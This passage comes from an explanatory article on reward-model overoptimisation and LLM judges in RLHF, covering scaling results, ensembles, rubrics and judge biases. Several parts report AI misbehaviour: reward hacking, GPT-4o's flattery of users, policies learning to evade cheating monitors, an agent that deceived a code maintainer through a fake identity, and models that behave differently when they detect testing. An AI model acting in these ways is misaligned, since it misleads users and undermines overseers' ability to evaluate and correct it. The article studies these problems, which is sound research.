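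More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, however they reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this.

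In a test with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy exploited the score about as much as the smaller one. It started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by today's standards.

As in the summarisation work, reinforcement learning moved the policy further than best-of-n did to produce the same gain or the same damage. A limit of 10 nats on that distance therefore means something quite different for each method. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

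The constants also separate the two effects described earlier. If random error were the only problem, gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline, and so most of b, to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. The slower rise is reflected in a, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

### What a simulated human cannot show

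One question in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n returned with a small proxy of 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
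| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer to the riddle is a sponge. Best-of-10 sampling selects it, but larger samples don't, because the proxy scores tornadoes and drill holes higher. The gold model, however, also scores the best-of-30,000 answer, a pothole, above the sponge, so the experiment counts the pothole as the best answer of all. One riddle is weak evidence about the averages, but it shows that the experiment can't detect the gold model's own mistakes.

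Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which they described as the main limitation of their work. Their example of the second gap came from the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, where a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Collecting more labels from people who couldn't tell the difference would have rewarded the same behavior.

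Unlike people, the gold model also never contradicted itself. All the reward models were built on the same GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared errors that a person wouldn't make. The researchers considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

### Fresh labels and a limit on distance

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model before the policy has moved too far. Stiennon and colleagues did this between their successive reward models. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what it is worth. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

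d(a − b log d + b log k)

With k rounds, the improvement over a single run at distance d is b × d × log k. At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much gold reward, and training could continue to four times that distance before quality fell.

This estimate is optimistic. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but neither assumption had been tested. It also implies that unlimited rounds would bring unlimited gains, which can't be right. Fresh labels don't reduce the part of the shortfall caused by random error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) examines problems that repeated rounds can themselves cause.

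In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. A limit on distance is still useful, but setting it requires human ratings or a separate validation reward model, because the reward model's own score doesn't show when quality has peaked.

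The right limit depends on the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how. In their model, quality follows a bell curve, and a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats. Ignoring constants, the best achievable gain is

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The log M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The developer can't do better than find the best of those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

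By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify moving the policy only another 2.3 nats. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 12%. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for another method of shifting the policy towards high scores.

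The rule applies to comparisons chosen in advance, without knowing which responses are good. Labelling each new policy's outputs breaks that assumption, because the policy already favours promising responses. The rule therefore implies that collecting more of the old comparisons soon brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish how much better fresh ones do.

### Several reward models at once

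Another remedy uses the fact that separately trained reward models often disagree about strange outputs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a constant times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

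Suppose five reward models score a garbled summary at 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.6 and 0.2, and a sound one at 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9.

| | Garbled summary | Sound summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Four of the five have been fooled, so the mean picks the garbled summary. The two cautious rules pick the sound one.

Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' design with public models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among real labellers. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores showed any overoptimisation, even with reversed labels. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when some labels were reversed. Compared with a typical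 single reward model, ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30% without reversed labels and 75% with them.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a β of 0.01, which barely reduced quality. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a β of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

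Ensembles can't help when every member makes the same mistake. Five reward models built from the same pretrained model and labels will probably share any preference for length or apologies they learned from those labels, so even the lowest of their five scores for a long or apologetic answer would be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

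### Caution where data are thin

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much harm a reward model's rare errors can do. They measured its error as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the language model's ordinary outputs. The error on a rare output can be large even if this average is small. If the reward model is exactly right except on one output in 10,000, which it overrates by 1, its average squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 draws such an output about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 draws one 63% of the time, and the overrated output will often score highest.

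They proved that the shortfall from the best achievable answer is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, since more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second is the square root of n times the average squared error, and it grows without limit as n increases. In the example, it is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000. They also proved that the harm does grow this fast in some cases. The best n is an intermediate value, but it may differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer usually can't know it.

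Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n sets a threshold for each prompt and discards answers that score below it. It then picks one of the remaining answers at random, with probability proportional to how far each scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, answers scoring 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 have chances in the ratio 1 to 2 to 5, so the top one is picked 62.5% of the time, whereas best-of-n would always pick it. A rare, overrated answer can still be picked, but drawing more samples doesn't make that certain. Huang and colleagues proved that their method's guarantee, unlike that of best-of-n, doesn't get worse as n grows.

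They tested it on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models, listed here from smallest to largest. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single sample, with margins of about 1 point.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
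| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Selecting answers with the weakest reward model had given worse results than no selection, and the cautious method corrected this. It made no clear difference with the two strongest reward models. On two other sets of problems, the differences were mostly too small to be statistically significant. The researchers also reported the best of several caution settings for each row of results, and a developer without an answer key would have to guess which setting to use.

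### Remedies from 2026

The April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that no single kind of remedy is enough, because an unreliable score stays unreliable when optimisation pressure is reduced, and even a reshaped score is vulnerable to heavy pressure. It recommends both changing the reward and limiting how far the policy moves. This fits Coste and colleagues' results with PPO, where the ensemble and the KL penalty worked better together than either did alone.

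*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which reported the reward model that overrated apologies, also presents a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without waiting for labels. The paper reports that the policy's internal activations differed when it produced overoptimised responses. The method feeds these activations to the reward model during training, so its scores can change along with the policy.

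A developer can also run an automatic monitor during training and penalise any cheating it detects, but the policy may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Instead of penalising the detected cases, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what the policy learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also remove cheating that the monitor had missed, while the policy still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

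### When people reward the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

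OpenAI's preliminary explanation was that a combination of changes caused the problem. Still, the usual remedy is to collect new human judgments of the model's latest outputs, and the thumbs ratings were exactly that. Because some users prefer to be agreed with, a reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still have rewarded flattery, and neither an ensemble nor a KL penalty would have identified this as a mistake.

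Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method, gave a much broader warning in November 2026. He told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, since it gives a model an incentive to score well rather than to help people. Field wrote that AI systems "are learning to game this grading process".

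Christiano's example was a Claude agent given a challenge by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created a second identity, posing as a user, to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The example shows a model deceiving a person who stood in its way, not a policy exploiting a reward model, and Field's report doesn't trace the behaviour to any particular training signal.

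*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The summariser that wrote "pls halp" was hacking its reward without any awareness that a reward model existed. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might notice is seeking reward but not hacking it. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured come from models that hack their reward without seeking it. Christiano is worried about models that do both.

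The same experiments also support the view that overoptimisation is manageable as long as the data are renewed. Quality rises before it falls as optimisation continues, and larger reward models and more comparisons delay the fall. Developers can stop early, label the new outputs and start again. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were optimised much less than those at the far end of the curve.

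In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from the same month, Christiano accepts part of this. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives any single current approach at most even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

The disagreement is about whether people will keep recognising bad outputs. Anyone can tell that the overoptimised summaries are bad, so a few hundred new comparisons would probably have taught the reward model to score them lower. Flattery is harder to catch because labellers may enjoy it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an even harder case, which Christiano raised in another of the lectures. He said that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking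 for. New labels on such a model's outputs would record how it behaves when it expects to be graded.

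## How a language model became the judge

A reward model gets its standards from thousands of comparisons, whereas an LLM judge gets them from a written prompt. To compare the two summaries of the dating post, a developer might send a judge:

1. an instruction to compare two summaries of a Reddit post
2. the criteria, such as accuracy and coverage, often with a warning to ignore the order and length of the summaries
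3. the post and both summaries
4. the form of the reply, for example a short explanation followed by A, B or "tie".

The judge writes its reply token by token, and a program extracts the verdict. The judge needs no training on the task, so a developer can start without any labels and change the standards by rewriting the prompt.

For questions with a right answer, the prompt can also include a reference answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer. It could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to work out its own solution first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate request and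 then received that solution as a reference.

A judge can also rate one output at a time, say from 1 to 10, which avoids comparing every pair. Zheng and colleagues warned that ratings can miss small differences between outputs and are likely to change more than comparisons do when a developer switches judges. In their tests, GPT-4's ratings and its comparisons matched people's clear preferences equally often, but the ratings produced more ties.

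### Reading a score from the probabilities

Suppose a judge rates Summary B and gives a probability of 60% to the token "7" and 40% to "8". It prints 7, the more likely rating. The average weighted by probability is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. If Summary A gets 90% on 7 and 10% on 8, the judge prints 7 again, but the average is 7.1. The printed ratings tie, while the averages put Summary B ahead. In general,

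score = sum over all ratings r of r × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability of the token for rating r. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averages, judges that gave their verdict straight away beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. A likely reason is that a model that has just argued for a 7 gives nearly all its probability to 7, which leaves little for the average to add.

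For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct, the score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that using only the printed answer creates many ties and discards most of the ranking information.

One pitfall of reading scores this way is that models often put almost all their probability on one rating, even without reasoning first. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) deals with this by calculating the average at a temperature of 10, which flattens the distribution. If a judge puts 99.9% on 7 and 0.1% on 8, the plain average is 7.001 and the flattened one is about 7.33.

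Each rating also has to be a single token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that wrote its ratings from 0 to 100 one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would have mistaken an 85 for an 8. The model must also be likely to write one of the ratings rather than something else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) includes a check of this for summaries rated from 1 to 5, in which the five digits together always had at least 99.97% of the probability.

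### From critic to labeller to judge

Language models first helped labellers and later replaced them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

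To test whether critiques help, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model. The summaries' writers considered 73% of the labellers' objections valid without help and 71% with it, so labellers weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote. Help with finding flaws also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

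The same models could estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw. Choosing summaries by this estimate worked better than choosing them by how severe the critiques were, and Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that the gap shrank with larger models. They took this to mean that the models probably had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write some of the preference labels. The model read two responses and chose the less harmful one in a multiple-choice format. It worked from about 16 written principles, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). People still compared responses for helpfulness. The team mixed the two kinds of label, trained an ordinary reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning as before. Google later extended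 the method to helpfulness and summaries, according to the same survey.

A judge can also score outputs directly, without a reward model, which makes its agreement with people more important. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to measure that agreement. It has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

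The best-known result, from 2023, is that GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures cover the first part of each question and exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. These exclusions removed over a third of the votes in the comparison with GPT-4. If the excluded votes are counted as ties, the figures are 66% and 63%, and guessing would get 33%.

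Agreement also depended on the gap between the two models, rising from about 70% when they were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Training and selection usually involve outputs from a single policy, which are closer to the evenly matched case.

### Reward models that write before they score

Some newer scorers combine a judge's written reasoning with a reward model's training. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind trained a language model to answer whether a solution was correct. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as Saunders and colleagues had done for flaws. The verifier could also reason in writing before answering, in which case the researchers averaged its scores over several attempts.

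DeepSeek's generalist reward model, from 2025, first writes principles suited to the question, then uses them to criticise the responses, and finally scores each response. The principles and critiques vary between attempts, so DeepSeek samples several and adds up the scores. Seven scores from 1 to 10 give a total from 7 to 70, which makes ties less common. DeepSeek trained the model to give scores that match labelled preferences, so comparisons still shape what it rewards.

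Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a better training signal, as the *RRC* experiments showed.

### Rubrics

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show what was good or bad about it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had labellers mark errors in answers, and trained three reward models, one each for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The first two scored an answer piece by piece. In one illustration, the claim that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes gets −0.5 for accuracy, and the correct statement in the next sentence, that it boils at a lower temperature there, gets +0.5. The total reward was a weighted sum, and changing the weights changed how the policy wrote.

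A rubric applies the same idea without training a model for each quality. It is a list of criteria with weights, usually written for one particular question. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a program calculates the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

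Here is a possible rubric for the dating post, with a negative weight for an error.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that this is a first date | 3 | No | Yes |
| Asks for tips | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the beach | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says how recently they met | 1 | Yes | No |
| Contradicts the post | −4 | No | No |

The positive weights add up to 9. Summary A earns 6/9, or 0.67, and Summary B earns 8/9, or 0.89. If Summary B wrongly put the date next week, it would lose 4 points and fall to 0.44.

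A developer who cares more about how recently the two met can raise that criterion's weight from 1 to 4. Summary A then earns 9/12, or 0.75, and Summary B earns 8/12, or 0.67, so the order reverses. An ordinary reward model would need new comparisons to learn the same change. But whoever sets the weights now makes a choice that labellers used to make case by case, as when they weighed coverage against accuracy in the summary about the bride-to-be.

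Yes-or-no verdicts also produce coarse rewards. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question, and six get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied, and training with GRPO can't favour any one of the six best responses over the other five.

Zhang and colleagues trained small policies on medical and scientific questions to compare several ways of running a rubric judge. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings and gave better policies than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings gave better policies in seven of the eight comparisons that used the stronger of the two judges, even though they made that judge's verdicts less accurate. Many of the differences were small, and larger language models, rather than people, supplied both the verdicts treated as correct and the final grades.

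Policies usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, especially with the weaker judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead a weak judge to a mistaken verdict. But an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so it may not describe how the judge decided. Asking about all the criteria in one request saved money but made the weaker judge more lenient, particularly on criteria early in the list.

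### Judges against trained scorers

RewardBench 2, where a small reward model beat the general-purpose judges, mostly tests whether a scorer can spot a correct response. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models and general-purpose judges on people's actual choices. The test set had 6,858 votes from Arena, a site where users give two anonymous models the same request and choose the better result. In these votes, users were choosing between websites the models had built.

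Gemini 3 Flash, prompted as a judge, predicted 65.6% of the votes when given only the code and 69.1% with a recording of an AI agent clicking through both websites. A reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 20,160 earlier votes and given such recordings, predicted 70.2% according to the paper's introduction and 70.8% according to its results section. The recording therefore improved Gemini's accuracy by 3.5 points, more than the one or two points by which the reward model beat it, although the reward model had the harder task of judging newer and more advanced websites than those it had trained on.

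Chi and colleagues note that a reward model is cheaper to run but don't give prices. Recent prices are available for decision models, which are similar to reward models. A decision model is usually a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. It can read both responses at once, whereas most reward models score each one alone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares eight decision models with LLM judges. The table shows five judges from 2026 and two of the decision models. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge or decision model chose the response marked as preferred in public training datasets, whose labels are not always reliable.

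| Scorer | Type | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM judge | 80% | $7.28 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM judge | 80% | $1.48 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | LLM judge | 76% | $2.59 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | LLM judge | 72% | $1.50 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM judge | 72% | $0.31 | 2.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 78% | $0.04 | 0.25 |
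| Perplexity Decider | Decision model | 75% | $0.02 | 0.38 |

Perplexity fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to make its Decider, so those two rows compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by three points, and the cost fell by a factor of 75, mostly because the Decider doesn't write an explanation.

At these prices, scoring InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes once each would cost about $1,900 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $10 with Jev. A large developer can afford either, but a judge that takes several seconds can hold up training, and a rubric with ten criteria may need ten requests per response. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as two decision models, but against each one they were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The cost gap was similar for finding the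 first wrong step in an AI agent's work, where *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 tasks for an LLM judge and $0.06 to $0.73 for a decision model.

An LLM judge costs more to run than a reward model, but it can also explain its verdict. A developer can read why the judge rejected a response and correct the prompt if the reason is bad, which isn't possible with only a score such as 0.4. Writing the explanation may also make the verdict more accurate, though *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the gain from the extra tokens varies between benchmarks and subjects. The explanation may be incomplete, since the results of Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model's written objections can leave out flaws that affect its score.

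### Order, length and authorship

To test for order bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed both answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. The test was hard because the two answers were very similar. But when the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude's consistency rose to 56%, and its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. A small change of wording can therefore alter a judge's verdicts for reasons unrelated to the criteria.

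Newer judges are much less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues sent some prompts twice unchanged to measure how often verdicts change by chance, then subtracted that rate. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the five judges from 2026.

The order of the outputs still matters when they are close and the judge is an older model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarised 200 Guardian science articles at nearly equal length. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then chose between the summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge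 and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality.

The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the cost. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before choosing. Together these changes cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. In the 2023 tests, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost of each request. These gains in consistency don't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

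Like reward models, judges have also favoured longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one by repeating the list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In the Guardian test, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the models chose their own length. This dropped to 57% after the researchers made the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage.

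The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested have the opposite fault. All five ruled against the better answer too often when it contained padding. They also marked down good answers that cited a source, but this may have been sound judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. An emotional tone also changed their verdicts, and here they were no better than the judges from 2024. Removing an old bias evidently doesn't prevent a new one, so a developer who changes judges has to test for biases again.

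A preference for a judge's own outputs is harder to establish. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to settle the question. The main difficulty, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains, is that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Tasks with checkable answers are one way round this, since a preference for a wrong answer can't reflect quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that use such tasks, and others in which judges favoured models from the same family or models that behave like them.

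Recent results on whether judges favor their own outputs are mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to give their own outputs higher scores. In the Guardian test, the one judge that had also written summaries showed no overall preference for its own. Using a judge from another company keeps a model from scoring its own outputs, but it doesn't remove bias from any preferences the two models share.

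### Whose preferences a judge represents

Supporters of LLM judges can cite their agreement with human votes. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and in 2026 a prompted judge came within two points of a reward model trained on 20,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues suggested that LLM judges agree with people because the models have often been trained with RLHF, so they already have a good deal of information about what people like. A judge can also catch people's mistakes. When the researchers showed people GPT-4's explanations for judgments that differed from their own, people found the explanations reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

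That last figure can also count against judges, because a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is right. Agreement looks worse when people give graded ratings instead of choosing between two answers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on seven sets of such ratings, and on every set the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. On a sample from HelpSteer2, three inexpensive LLM judges gave the same helpfulness rating as people 39% to 55% of the time, while giving every response the same rating would have matched people's ratings 60% of the time. The judges mostly rated lower than people did, which would do no harm if they were equally strict with every response.

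Errors do more damage when judges share them. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A panel of judges from several companies would therefore miss most of these errors, and a developer who saw the judges agree might trust the verdict too much. Some of the disagreement with people may come from noise in the human ratings, or from conventions that the raters followed but the prompts didn't mention.

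*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. This contrast is overstated, since Ziegler and colleagues' labellers shared a preference for copied sentences. But it explains why a judge that is as accurate as a labeller on each pair can still be a worse source of training data, because a policy can exploit a steady bias more easily than random mistakes.

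Developers therefore need to measure a judge's agreement with people for each task, using labels from the people whose preferences matter. High agreement on chatbot answers from 2023 is weak evidence of agreement on book summaries or medical advice. Without such labels, the standard comes from the judge's training and from whoever wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues could count their labellers and report where some of them came from and how old they were, but a developer who uses another company's judge usually can't find out whose comparisons shaped it.

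## What happens when a judge does the selecting

Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy prompt and two answers to a hard one.

| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first answer | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Easy prompt, second answer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard prompt, first answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Hard prompt, second answer | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Best-of-2 with this judge returns the first answer to both prompts, though the second answer is better both times. The two columns still have a high correlation, about 0.97, which comes entirely from the difference between the easy prompt and the hard one.

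Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores removes the difference between prompts. The true qualities become −0.05 and +0.05 for each prompt, and the judge's scores become +0.025 and −0.025. The within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between these remainders, is −1. Best-of-n depends only on the remainders because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

A second measure, recovery, is the share of the possible improvement that the judge captures:

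recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. Here the judge's picks average 0.50, random picks 0.55 and the best picks 0.60, so recovery is (0.50 − 0.55)/(0.60 − 0.55), or −100%. Choosing at random would give 0%, and always choosing the best answer would give 100%.

### Best of four on 5,000 prompts

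In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both quantities on 5,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, which the paper names as GPT-5, rated each response from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation. The response with the highest score was selected, with ties broken at random.

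| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 67% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best response | 31.6% |

Random choice would find the best response about 25% of the time.

Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference labels. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge with no ability to choose between responses to the same prompt could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41, while one that ranked them perfectly would have reached only about 0.63.

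Ties made the judge's weak ranking worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so similar responses often got the same one. When it scored two responses differently, it put the better one first 67.6% of the time, but this falls to 55.2% if ties are broken at random. For 99% of 500 sampled prompts, two or more responses shared the top score, so the judge could usually rule out some responses but not pick a single best one.

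Without ties, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation between quality and score, whatever the number of samples, provided that both follow bell curves within each prompt. If the correlation is ρ, a response that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, ρ standard deviations better than average. The top score in a group is typically as many standard deviations above average as the top quality is, so selecting the top-scoring response captures a share ρ of the possible gain. By this rule Landesberg's judge should have recovered 27%. It recovered six points less, which the paper attributes to ties and other departures from these assumptions.

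In this simple model, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is enough for best-of-4 to raise quality by about 0.28 standard deviations and best-of-64 by about 0.63, as long as the judge's errors are random rather than systematic.

### Where the labels came from

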